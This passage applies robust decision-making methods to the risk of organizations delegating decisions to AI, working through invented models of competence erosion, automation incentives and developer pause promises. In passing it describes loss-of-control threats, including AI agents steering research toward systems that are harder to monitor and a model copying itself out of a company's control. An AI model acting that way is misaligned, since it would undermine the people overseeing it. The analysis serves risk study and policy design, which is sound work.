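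Without equations that describe how uncertain factors lead from the present arrangement to a later one, an ensemble has no futures to sample. The coalition metrics describe a single arrangement, given by a list of members and a voting rule. An analyst could feed in thousands of arrangements, but PRIM would only rediscover the definition of failure, for example that failure requires at least three AI members.

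Suppose that each year an AI system has a 5 percent chance of taking over any seat that a person still holds, and that no seat ever goes back. After 20 years, the chance that AI systems hold at least three of the five seats is about 75 percent. If each AI seat also has a 5 percent chance of returning to a person each year, that figure falls to about 39 percent. Both rates are invented, and an exploratory study could vary them and apply a failure criterion to each run.

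The criterion is the model's main contribution to this kind of study. Organizations can check it against their own procedures, whereas Sahoo's C has no agreed unit. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the composition of coalitions over time, setting minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields, and testing whether an organization could still restore human decision-making. Boudreaux adds trends that could serve as signposts, including how often people override an AI's recommendation, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. RAND is also developing "agency audits" for new models.

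Override rates can fall because people stop checking, though, or because the AI gets better and there is less to correct. An auditor could tell the two apart by inserting a few recommendations known to be bad and counting how many the staff catch.

Measurement could start with AI developers. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), people at these companies still set the overall direction and make the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead. In one project at Anthropic, AI agents designed every experiment and people did little of importance except choose the direction. Counting who approves releases in such a company would show no change, even as AI agents made more of the choices that determine what comes up for approval. The same paper describes the transfer of decision-making itself as a step change in risk, because AI agents could then steer research toward systems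 that are harder to monitor, or approve the release of unsafe ones.

### Why competing firms automate too much

Neither model explains well why institutions would keep delegating if they could see the danger. Competition is one possible reason. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) describes a model by Falk and Tsoukalas in which firms automate too much because each keeps its whole saving on labor but bears only a small share of the resulting loss in demand. Their model covers demand and income but has no variable for who makes decisions, and the owners remain in charge of their firms throughout.

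The mechanism works through spending. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. The worker then has less to spend, and all the firms in the sector lose some sales. If s is the saving per task, ℓ the spending the sector loses per task, N the number of firms, and k a measure of how quickly further automation gets more expensive, then

share of tasks each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k

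share that gives the highest joint profit = (s − ℓ) / k

with both limited to values between 0 and 1. Suppose the wage is 1, the saving is 0.40, the lost spending is 0.30 and k is 1. Joint profit is highest when firms automate 10 percent of tasks. A single firm would choose exactly that, because it bears the whole loss itself. Two competing firms would each automate 25 percent, and ten would each automate 37 percent.

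The trap is at its worst when automation has no extra adjustment costs and the lost spending exceeds the saving. Suppose the loss is 0.50, the saving is still 0.40, and there are ten firms. A firm that automates a task gains 0.40 and loses 0.05 in sales, its tenth of the lost spending, so it comes out ahead whatever its rivals do. When all ten automate, each loses 0.50 in sales for every 0.40 it saves. Owners and workers both end up poorer, and an agreement to hold back would fail because each firm would profit from breaking it.

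The gap between the two shares is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, and it depends on displaced workers losing income. If they quickly found work at the same pay, ℓ would be zero and firms would automate the right amount. If they found better-paid work, ℓ would be negative and firms would automate too little. More competitors widen the gap. AI that produces more per task also widens it, because each firm then hopes to take customers from its rivals, although these gains cancel out when all firms do the same.

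A tax on each automated task can close the gap if it equals the loss the firm imposes on others. For ten firms in the first example, this tax is 0.27 and brings each firm back to 10 percent. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change the firms' choices, because neither affects whether automating one more task is profitable. These results come from a model with one sector, one period and identical firms.

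The distinction between private gain and shared loss is useful for modeling delegation. Banks that let AI trade faster than any person can follow might each gain business, while the regulator's loss of oversight affects the whole market. A bank that slowed down alone would lose that business and restore very little oversight. But some losses from delegation fall on whoever delegates. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which relates the erosion of workers' capabilities to the layoff model, concludes that the firm that causes this loss also bears it. When firms are identical, adding the erosion to the model leaves the automation rates and the corrective tax unchanged. A bank whose staff forget how to assess a loan has a selfish reason to keep them in practice, even if its managers ignore that reason. An analyst therefore has to decide how much of each loss is shared before assuming that competition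 makes it worse.

The form of the competition is also uncertain, and it affects which policies would work. In *The Reverse Big Push*, firms choose between replacing their workers with AI and giving it to them as a tool. Under some intermediate conditions, each option is the more profitable one when most other firms choose it too, because a sector that keeps paying wages also keeps its customers. A credible agreement to keep workers could then hold, since no firm would gain by leaving it. In the layoff model, the same agreement would collapse and only the tax would work.

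### What each model allows an ensemble to contain

| | Policy myopia | Decisive coalitions | Layoff model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | Capacity falls below a threshold | One minimal coalition decides everything | Firms automate more than maximizes their joint profit |
| What drives delegation | Attention to crises, and falling capacity | Nothing; the analyst must add it | Savings that each firm keeps, with losses it mostly passes on |
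| Can it be reversed? | No; capacity can never rise | The metrics do not address it | Yes; the model has no memory |
| Factors to sample | δ, α, the threshold and the form of f | None until someone adds rates of change | Number of firms, wages, cost of AI, workers' spending and re-employment, adjustment costs |

The row on reversal matters most when analysts test adaptive policies. For example, a government may be deciding whether to limit delegation now or wait for a signpost, such as a falling override rate. With Sahoo's equation, each year of waiting permanently reduces capacity, so waiting looks reckless in any future where delegation continues. In the layoff model, a tax introduced ten years late produces the same level of automation as one introduced today. The delay costs only the profits and wages lost in the meantime, so waiting may look sensible if the tax has costs of its own.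 Neither result is evidence about whether the government should wait, because each follows from an assumption about reversal that the modeler made before running the model.

To inform this choice, an ensemble would have to treat the recovery rate as uncertain, ranging from no recovery, as in Sahoo's equation, to nearly instant recovery, as in the layoff model. It would also have to let recovery depend on who still has the authority to order it.

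## A small delegation model, from its futures to a policy

The illustrative model below has two uncertain factors, so it is small enough to take through the RDM cycle by hand. All its numbers are invented. It describes an organization that is under pressure from competitors to delegate decisions to AI, and whose staff lose competence as they make fewer decisions themselves.

### One hundred futures

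Competition sets d, the share of decisions delegated, at a multiple of 10 percent from 10 to 100. Human competence starts at 100 points and erodes by E × d points a year, where E is the yearly loss if the staff delegated everything and ranges from 1 to 10. Training restores up to 3 points a year. If the staff delegate half their decisions and E is 4, they lose 2 points a year and training makes up the loss. If E is 8, they lose 4 points a year and training restores only 3, so competence falls by a point every year.

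Control counts as lost when erosion is at least as large as restoration, because the staff then never repair the damage. A future therefore fails if E × d ≥ 3. The model uses competence as a proxy for control, so it leaves out organizations whose staff could still do the work but have no authority to take it back.

Ten values of d and ten of E give 100 futures, and 43 of them are failures:

| Delegated share | Lowest E at which control is lost | Failures among ten futures |
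|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 |
| 20% | none | 0 |
| 30% | 10 | 1 |
| 40% | 8 | 3 |
| 50% | 6 | 5 |
| 60% | 5 | 6 |
| 70% | 5 | 6 |
| 80% | 4 | 7 |
| 90% | 4 | 7 |
| 100% | 3 | 8 |

In four of the 43 failures, erosion exactly equals restoration, for example with 60 percent delegated and an E of 5. Competence then holds steady until something else damages it, such as a wave of retirements, and never recovers from that damage. An analyst who thought it too strict to count these four as failures could require erosion to exceed restoration, which would leave 39.

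### Four boxes

PRIM peels thin slices off the ensemble. The thinnest slice here contains all the futures that share one value of a factor, such as the ten with 10 percent delegated. None of those ten fails, so removing them raises the density of failures from 43 to 48 percent. Removing the ten futures with an E of 1 would raise it by the same amount, since the two factors play the same part in the formula. If ties go to delegation, the next cut removes the futures with 20 percent delegated, and density rises to 54 percent.

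The third cut shows a weakness of coarse grids. Removing the futures with 30 percent delegated would discard ten futures, one of them a failure, and leave a density of 60.0 percent. Removing those with an E of 1 would discard eight futures and no failures, but leave a density of 59.7 percent. Plain PRIM therefore gives up a failure when it could have made a free cut, merely because the slice is larger. With the usual correction for the size of the slice, PRIM makes the free cut. It then passes through these four boxes:

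| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d at least 30%, E at least 3 | 64 | 43 | 100% | 67% |
| d at least 50%, E at least 4 | 42 | 38 | 88% | 90% |
| d at least 50%, E at least 5 | 36 | 35 | 81% | 97% |
| d at least 60%, E at least 5 | 30 | 30 | 70% | 100% |

Each box has two limits, so all four are equally easy to explain, and the choice depends on how the reader will use the description. The largest box is useful for ruling out danger because it contains every failure. An organization that is sure its delegation will stay below 30 percent, or that its E will be below 3, needs no policy. The box is a poor warning, though, because a third of the futures inside it are harmless.

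For a warning, the box with limits of 50 percent on delegation and 5 on E is probably the best choice. Raising the limit on E from 4 to 5 removes three successes and three failures from the box, leaving one success inside. Raising the limit on delegation to 60 percent would remove that last success and make the density perfect, but it would also remove five more failures, which few readers would accept.

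But this box misses eight failures. Four combine moderate delegation (30 or 40 percent) with an E of 8 or more, and the other four have an E of only 3 or 4 but at least 80 percent delegated. Capping delegation at 40 percent would not be safe, even though it would keep every future outside the box. Control would still be lost in 22 futures. Under the cap, all the futures that would have had more delegation end up at 40 percent, where an E of 8 is enough for failure.

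The misses occur because the boundary is the curve E × d = 3, which no box can follow exactly. An analyst could avoid the problem here by giving PRIM the product of the two factors as a third factor. A single limit on that product, at 3 points a year, would have perfect coverage and density. The right product is easy to see when the whole model fits in one line, but in a model with 20 factors and several equations, nobody knows beforehand which products to try.

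### Why 43 in 100 is not a probability

The chance of losing control would be 43 percent only if all ten values of d were equally likely, all ten values of E were equally likely, and d and E were independent. The example gives no reason to assume any of this. The share of futures that fail also depends on the ranges, as in the earlier ensembles. If E ran only from 1 to 5, 9 of 50 futures (18 percent) would fail. If it ran from 1 to 20, 129 of 200 (about 65 percent) would fail.

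The share of futures that fail also depends on whether delegation and erosion vary independently. Fast erosion might go together with heavy delegation, perhaps because organizations that delegate most also neglect their training. In the extreme case, 10 percent delegation always comes with an E of 1, 20 percent with an E of 2, and so on, and half of the ten remaining futures fail. Or organizations might delegate less where they know that skills fade quickly. If 10 percent delegation always comes with an E of 10, 20 percent with an E of 9, and so on, only two of the ten fail, even though the ranges are the same in both cases.

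Planners have run into this problem on the Colorado River. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* tests whether analysts can explore futures without favoring any of them. It compares four ways of sampling the river's future flows in a basin with hundreds of competing rights holders. One centers on recent history, two use climate projections and reconstructions of the distant past, and the last spans the other three. The factors that mattered most and the water users who were most secure differed across the four samples. Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, concludes that no way of exploring such problems is strictly neutral, and that analysts should vary the design of the sample too.

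The condition E × d ≥ 3 is the same in all these versions of the delegation model. At 50 percent delegation, for example, people who disagree about E only need to ask whether it is below 6.

### Caps, practice and stepwise cuts

A cap stops competition from pushing delegation above a fixed share. The drawback is the delegation forgone, which is the gap between the share competition would have set and the share the policy allows. A 50 percent cap forgoes nothing in futures where competition would have set the share at 50 percent or less, and between 10 and 50 percentage points in the others. The average over the whole ensemble is 15 points.

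Required practice, by contrast, increases restoration. Park and colleagues compare it to fire drills and cite the American aviation regulator's recommendation that pilots do more manual flying as a precedent. Suppose that required practice raises restoration from 3 to 5 points a year.

An adaptive policy could instead cut delegation by ten percentage points at a time for as long as competence is not being restored, using the yearly change in competence as its signpost. With an E of 5, this rule would lower an organization's delegation from 100 percent to 50 percent. With an E of 2, it would make no cuts.

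| Policy | Failures (of 100) | Average delegation forgone, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 0 |
| 50% cap | 34 | 15 |
| Required practice | 21 | 0 |
| 50% cap and practice | 6 | 15 |
| 40% cap and practice | 0 | 21 |
| 20% cap | 0 | 36 |
| Stepwise cuts | 0 | 15.6 |
| Stepwise cuts and practice | 0 | 5.6 |

The 50 percent cap sacrifices nearly as much as the stepwise cuts and prevents only nine failures. It restricts organizations whose staff would have kept their skills anyway, and it is too lax where E is 6 or more. The stepwise cuts avoid both mistakes because they respond to E without anyone having to know its value, much as the town's discharge rule responded to the lake.

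The table shows no downside to practice only because the model leaves out staff time. Adding practice to the stepwise cuts saves 10 points of delegation on average, so it is worthwhile if the organization values those points more than the staff time practice takes. The model also leaves out the resources needed to measure competence and to reorganize work after each cut.

Some of these comparisons depend on giving every future the same weight. In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that counting futures implicitly assigns them probabilities. Only one future will happen, so preferring the policy that succeeds in more futures looks a lot like treating all of them as equally likely.

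The objection applies to the choice between required practice, with 21 failures, and the 50 percent cap, with 34. Practice succeeds in 14 futures where the cap fails, but the cap succeeds in one where practice fails, the future in which everything is delegated and E is 5. Someone who thought that future likely enough could reasonably prefer the cap. If the analyst had sampled E only from 1 to 5, the ranking would have reversed, with no failures for the cap and one for practice.

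Stepwise cuts are better than a 20 percent cap whatever weights people choose, because both prevent every failure and the stepwise cuts don't forgo more delegation than the cap in any future. The comparison with a 40 percent cap plus practice does depend on the weights, because the stepwise cuts reduce delegation below 40 percent when E is 8 or more.

Ranking the policies by regret would also require deciding how to score a loss of control. Suppose the only choices are caps of 50 and 20 percent, and the score in each future is the percentage delegated, or zero if control is lost. The 20 percent cap then has a worst regret of 30 points, in futures where 50 percent would have been safe. The 50 percent cap has a worst regret of 20, so minimax regret selects it even though it loses control in 34 futures. If a loss of control scores below −10, minimax regret selects the 20 percent cap instead.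 Mogensen and Thorstad argue that where avoiding catastrophe is paramount, a policy should have to meet a fixed standard, because how bad a catastrophe is does not depend on what else people could have done. Counting failures uses a fixed standard, although the count still needs weights.

The zeros in the table also don't show how long the stepwise cuts take. Suppose everything is delegated, E is 10, and the organization makes one cut a year. Competence falls by 7 points in the first year, by 6 in the second, and by 28 in all before the eighth cut brings delegation down to 20 percent. Competence then rises by a point a year, so full repair takes another 28 years. If the organization reviewed delegation only every five years, competence would reach zero before the end of year 18. This future would still count as a success in the model, because training keeps restoring 3 points a year even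 when nobody is left who knows how to do the work.

### When skilled people do the training

Much of what experts know is hard to write down, and novices learn it by working beside them. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, builds an economic model of this in which each novice ends up with the skill of the expert who trained them. In the model, automating junior work can slow growth even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, because some novices move to weaker mentors. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly argues that junior staff who never do the routine work will not develop the judgment they need to oversee AI later.

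The delegation model can represent this with one change. Let c be the remaining competence as a fraction of the original, and let restoration be 3 × c points a year instead of 3. Competence now recovers only if

c > E × d / 3

At full competence, this condition is the same as the old one. As competence falls, restoration shrinks but erosion doesn't, so there is a tipping level, as in the shallow lake model.

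When E is 10, a cut to 20 percent delegation reduces erosion to 2 points a year, which is less than the 3 points that training restores at full competence. But if the organization notices the decline only when half its competence is gone, training restores just 1.5 points a year. The cut then only slows the decline, and no competence is left after about 47 years. A cut to 10 percent reduces erosion to 1 point a year, so the staff recover fully, which also takes about 47 years.

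The other values of E show the same pattern. The table gives the highest delegated share, in steps of ten points, at which competence recovers.

| E | Cut made at full competence | Cut made at half competence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 40% |
| 4 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 40% | 20% |
| 7 | 40% | 20% |
| 8 | 30% | 10% |
| 9 | 30% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% |

A planner using the original model might have written a rule book that gives, for each E, the share to cut to from the middle column. Those cuts work in all 100 futures under the original equation. Under the new equation, they fail in all 43 futures that needed a cut if the organization notices only when competence is down to half.

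The claim "holds in every future" was therefore true only under one equation for restoration, and testing more values of d and E could not have revealed the problem. An analyst should report which equations a policy has held under, as well as how many futures.

With this change, a 20 percent cap in force from the beginning still has no failures, because competence never falls far enough for the weaker training to matter. The same cap imposed at half competence fails in 22 futures.

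A rule that keeps cutting until measured competence rises does better than the rule book, because it does not rely on the equation. In the example with an E of 10, it would keep cutting from 20 percent to 10. If every organization that noticed at half competence cut straight to the share in the last column, the average delegation forgone during the recovery would be 24.8 points instead of 15.6.

Cutting by one step a year is riskier now. With everything delegated and an E of 10, an organization that starts cutting after the first year of decline reaches 20 percent delegation with 67.5 points of competence left, just above the tipping level of 66.7. If it starts a year later, 20 percent is no longer low enough. If it starts at half competence, it has to end delegation altogether. Competence then falls to about 12 points, and recovery takes about 70 years.

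Researchers disagree about whether organizations would notice so late. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, calls the loss of existing skills the most visible of the harms it considers, because people start doing worse on assessments they used to pass. It says the remedy is straightforward in principle, which is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. By contrast, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws on an irony of automation described by Bainbridge (1983), that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it matters most. It cites evidence that long use of AI reduces people's vigilance and their ability to spot abnormalities, both of which they would need to notice the decline.

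The two accounts fit different workplaces. A hospital that regularly tests its doctors without AI assistance should see a decline in skill early, while a ministry that only ever sees assisted work may not find out until the AI system fails. The level of competence at which people notice the decline therefore belongs among the ensemble's uncertain factors, with a range from almost full to well below half.

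The equation for restoration is also open to dispute. Manuals, recordings and outside teachers could supply some training without the organization's own experts, although Ide argues that people usually need tacit knowledge to use written instructions. If more than 1 of the 3 points came from such sources, the cut to 20 percent would work at half competence after all.

Erosion may also depend on competence. In the new version, restoration shrinks with competence but erosion stays at E × d, so people with little skill left can lose as many points a year as experts. In the equations of Park and colleagues, people forget in proportion to what they still know. If erosion here becomes E × d × c, competence appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The cut to 20 percent then works at any level of competence, though recovery from a competence of one half takes about 70 years.

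So the trap appears when one term depends on competence and disappears when both do. An analyst who tried only one alternative equation could easily end up too alarmed or too confident, depending on which one it was. Running all three versions and reporting the policies that work in all of them would be safer. The 20 percent cap works in all three if it is in force from the beginning.

### A cap that people evade

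Every policy so far assumes that people obey it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44 percent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organization's rules, and 61 percent had avoided revealing that they used AI. These are shares of people rather than decisions, so they can't be used to estimate how much delegation would continue under a cap, but they suggest that an analyst shouldn't assume there would be none.

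Let q be the share of the excess delegation that continues in secret. If competition would have set delegation at 100 percent and the cap is 20 percent, the excess is 80 percentage points. With a q of 25 percent, actual delegation is 20 + 0.25 × 80, or 40 percent. The table gives the number of failures under the original equation for restoration, on the assumption that people who evade a cap also skip the same share of the extra practice.

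| Policy | q = 10% | q = 25% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cap | 0 | 10 | 26 |
| 40% cap and practice | 0 | 8 | 22 |
| Stepwise cuts | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The 20 percent cap begins to fail when q reaches 12.5 percent. The stepwise cuts keep working at higher values of q because hidden delegation still erodes competence, which triggers further cuts to the official limit, to zero if necessary. When half the excess continues, even a complete ban leaves too much delegation in 15 futures.

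This advantage depends on what the organization measures. If it tests people without AI, the loss shows up whether or not they admit to delegating. If it relies on reported AI use, or judges competence by AI-assisted work, the rule isn't triggered and the official limit doesn't change.

Late notice and evasion are worse together. In the earlier future where everything is delegated and E is 10, training depends on remaining skill and nobody notices the decline until half the competence is gone. Cutting delegation to 10 percent is enough there with full compliance, but it fails once about 6 percent of the excess delegation continues. A complete ban fails once 15 percent continues.

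In RDM, analysts would use these failures to redraft the policy. One option is to require practice. If that raises restoration to 5 × c, training at half competence still restores 2.5 points a year. The cut to 20 percent then works again with full compliance, and the cut to 10 percent works even if people evade up to about 17 percent of the excess, provided that they do the practice. Yearly tests without AI would also help, because the first cut would come earlier, while most of the competence is still there.

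## Frontier AI safety policies: proposals to stress-test them

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have real rules similar to the invented one that the organization in the small model followed for cutting delegation. These rules are in their frontier AI safety policies. A company names the capabilities it considers dangerous, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. These policies look well suited to RDM because they include signposts and prepared responses. But as of October 2026, no published study appears to have run the full method on such a policy, or on any other policy for delegation to AI. There are several proposals, a pilot without a simulation, some simulated tests of a single rule, and a series of crisis exercises.

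### Proposals and a pilot

A 2023 proposal would combine RDM with agent-based models, which simulate many actors who each follow their own rules. The actors would be governments, AI companies, civil society groups and users. The analyst would search for combinations of measures as in the lake studies, repeat the search in the futures where those combinations fail, and test the results in tens of thousands of futures. The proposal sketches applications to fairness and existential risk, and describes both sketches as rough and preliminary.

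Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have internal triggers for stricter safeguards, but they sort these triggers by type of hazard and each company applies only its own. The policies give no explicit trigger or response for some cases that fall between these types, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself. Companies and governments might discuss such a case for the first time during a crisis.

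Mengesha recommends RDM as an alternative to planning around contested forecasts, but the concrete proposal is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and a company that ignored its own trigger could forfeit a bond. Experts would choose the scenarios by hand, so the registry would not be an ensemble. But modelers could learn from the filings how other actors intend to respond, which they now have to guess.

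Another proposal from 2026 is to give AI policy institutes exploratory models for their own planning, either as open-source software or through a consultancy that adapts a common model to each institute. These models would address more specific questions, such as what to advise the American government if China blockaded Taiwan. The best advice might depend on whether the island's chip factories survived and whether the government had stockpiled chips, and an institute could prepare its advice for each combination in advance. The author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance.

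Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, come closest to a completed study. They asked what a government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis, whatever form it took. To keep their scenarios varied, they chose three binary distinctions for each of four classes of threat and looked for scenarios to fit the combinations. For loss of control, the distinctions were whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. A lack of variety skewed the list of capabilities that officials drew from an older American set of planning scenarios, in which 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism.

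The team's library has 28 scenarios. The team listed 65 government capabilities and used its own judgment to rate 13 of them, each at most twice. The ratings covered whether a capability would help in each scenario, whether a government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team judged that 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a government that lacked any of those 12 might be unable to respond.

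The team then ranked the capabilities under several decision rules. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of them. But under a rule that counted only decisive capabilities, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed model. Mengesha and colleagues consider the rankings tentative because few people supplied the ratings.

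Like RDM, this pilot covers many futures without assigning them probabilities, but it relies on the team's judgment instead of a model, so it cannot reveal a failure that the raters did not foresee. PRIM would also be of little use here, since a box drawn around a few of 28 handwritten scenarios would mostly reflect how the team had chosen them. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their counts. Without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios in the library determines how much each kind of scenario counts.

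*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses simulations to test a rule that sets how much authority an AI system should have over a sequence of decisions. The experimenter can deliberately make the simulated AI's behavior worse. The rule reduces the AI's authority when the evidence worsens and can restore it when the evidence improves. Like an RDM study, the experiments compare the rule with simpler ones on identical simulated paths. But they mainly show that the rule responds as intended under representative conditions, not where it would fail.

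### A few futures in depth

Governments already rehearse AI crises in another way, by taking part in exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises that RAND ran with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. All ten used one scenario, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) describes RAND's use of the same format for a robot insurgency.

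The participants' recommendations in the virus exercises depended on a few judgments, including whether AI merely helps existing attackers or changes the threat altogether, and whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. These disagreements are probably the most useful result for a modeler, who can use them to choose which assumptions to vary in an ensemble. Ten runs of one scenario cannot show whether a response would work in other futures, but participants can think of responses, and ways those responses could fail, that no modeler had included.

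In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, known for its detailed forecast AI 2027, asks people who propose a policy to write out a single plausible future in which the policy makes the world better. It says that many proposals fail this test. If people can't describe even one plausible success, that is a reason to doubt that the policy can work. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because the policy might fail in every other future. The test is most useful for discarding weak proposals before anyone builds an ensemble.

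### A promise to pause

One commitment is specific enough to analyze with RDM. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it replaced this promise in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha and colleagues instead write that any slowdown now depends on verifiable measures by rivals. An analyst should test both conditions because they can conflict. For example, a company might have a long lead over rivals that have promised nothing, or a short lead over one that has verifiably stopped.

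The table sets out the problem in XLRM form.

| | A developer's promise to pause |
|---|---|
| X, uncertain factors | The company's lead over its rivals; how long safeguards take to build; whether a pause speeds up or delays that work; whether tests detect dangerous capabilities; how rivals respond |
| L, policies | No promise; pause whenever safeguards are inadequate; pause only with a lead of a certain length; pause only if rivals verifiably do the same |
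| R, relations | Equations linking capability growth, work on safeguards and competition |
| M, measures | Months in which any company runs a dangerous model without adequate safeguards; income lost |

A small invented ensemble shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose a leading company has just built the first model with some dangerous capability. Adequate safeguards will take another 12 months if the company carries on as usual. A pause delays them by D months, perhaps because researchers need newer models to study or because the company earns less. The nearest rival reaches the same capability L months after the leader and does not pause. Both companies adopt the safeguards as soon as these are ready. Exposure is the number of months in which at least one company runs a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

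If the leader does not pause, exposure is 12 months. If it does, exposure begins only when the rival catches up, and lasts

12 + D − L months, or zero if this is negative.

Pausing therefore reduces exposure only when the lead (L) is longer than the delay (D). If L and D can each be 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 months, there are 25 futures. This example assumes that the revised promise requires a lead of at least 6 months.

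| Policy | Futures with at most 6 months' exposure | Longest exposure, in months | Worst regret, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0 of 25 | 12 | 12 |
| Original promise | 6 of 25 | 24 | 12 |
| Revised promise | 6 of 25 | 18 | 6 |

The two promises meet the standard in the same number of futures, because they differ only when the lead is shorter than 6 months, and in those futures a pause never brings exposure down to 6 months. Making no promise has the best worst case, and the revised promise has the smallest worst-case regret. As with the lake, people have to decide what counts as success before they can say which policy is better.

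The original promise lengthens exposure when the delay is longer than the lead. The revised promise can fail in two ways. With a lead of 3 months and no delay, the company does not pause, although a pause would have reduced exposure from 12 months to 9. With a lead of 6 months and a delay of 12, it pauses and lengthens exposure from 12 months to 18. The required lead should equal the delay, but nobody knows the delay, so any fixed requirement has the same weakness as the fixed policies in the Wonderland study.

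If pausing does not delay the safeguards, the original promise is at least as good as the revised one in every future. Pausing might even bring the safeguards forward, if the company moved engineers from building models to making them safe. In this example, then, the case for the revision depends on the belief that pausing would delay the safeguards. The example leaves out other arguments for the revision. For instance, a company that falls behind may have less influence over how carefully the next generation of models is built, and the analyst would need to model a second round to include this.

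The example also assumes that the company keeps its promise. Mengesha and colleagues write that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint when nobody verifies or enforces it. If a company abandons the original promise whenever its lead falls below 6 months, exposure in all 25 futures is the same as under the revised promise. Compliance is therefore another uncertain factor, as it was with the caps that people evaded.

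### Measured inputs and guesses

A serious ensemble would replace these invented ranges with evidence where it exists. The best evidence is on the growth of AI capabilities. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports that this length has doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023, and about every 196 days since 2019, when the series begins.

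The choice of rate greatly affects planning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), suggests that planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. Going from 16-hour tasks to a project of three working weeks (120 hours) takes about 2.9 doublings. That is about eight and a half months at the fastest of METR's three rates and nearly 19 months at the slowest. A safeguard that takes a year to build would be ready in time only at the slower rate.

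These rates are provisional limits. In March 2026 METR lowered recent models' values by up to 20 percent in a correction, and in May it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. All three rates also come from one series of measurements, so their range leaves out the possibility that progress stalls or speeds up further. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on scenarios from the OECD, which found too little evidence to rule out either. Xavier proposes rules for public bodies that are meant to remain usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates, though nobody has tested them. An ensemble should likewise include rates below and above METR's.

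Developers publish some figures on how much of their own research they delegate to AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reports that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Sarma and colleagues also propose a reassessment when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. A straight line from 1 percent in February through 26 percent in August reaches 50 percent in about February 2027. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology spreads, reaches it in early October 2026. Two points are too few to determine which curve is right, so the ensemble should include both.

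Anthropic's figure is also an imperfect measure of delegation. The company used its own models to rate the work, people still supervised the work, and "led" may not mean the same as "substantially automated". The figure is weak evidence about other organizations, because a company that builds AI is likely to delegate more of its work than a hospital or a ministry.

The quality of human oversight is much harder to measure. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI gave its agents, but this doesn't show how many mistakes people miss. Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems could escape competent oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies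 greatly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scores existing experiments for validity and finds only "weak plausibility" for loss of control. It attributes this to immature evaluation methods and warns against reading it as a sign of low risk.

| Input | Available evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in task length | Doubling times of 89 to 196 days | Measured, but unreliable above 16 hours |
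| Delegation in AI research | Under 1% to 26% in six months at one company | Measured by that company |
| Lead over rivals | Dates on which different companies' models reach the same test score | Measurable for released models only |
| Share of AI errors that overseers catch | How often people intervene | Mostly a guess |
| Effect of a pause on safeguards | No direct measurement | A guess |

In the pause example, the outcome depends on the lead and on how long a pause delays safeguards, and only the lead has been measured at all. Scenario discovery could show that the promise backfires when the delay is longer than the lead, but a company would not know whether it was in that situation. It could still learn something by recording, during any pause, whether its work on safeguards sped up or slowed down.

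### Late signals, secret data and rivals that react

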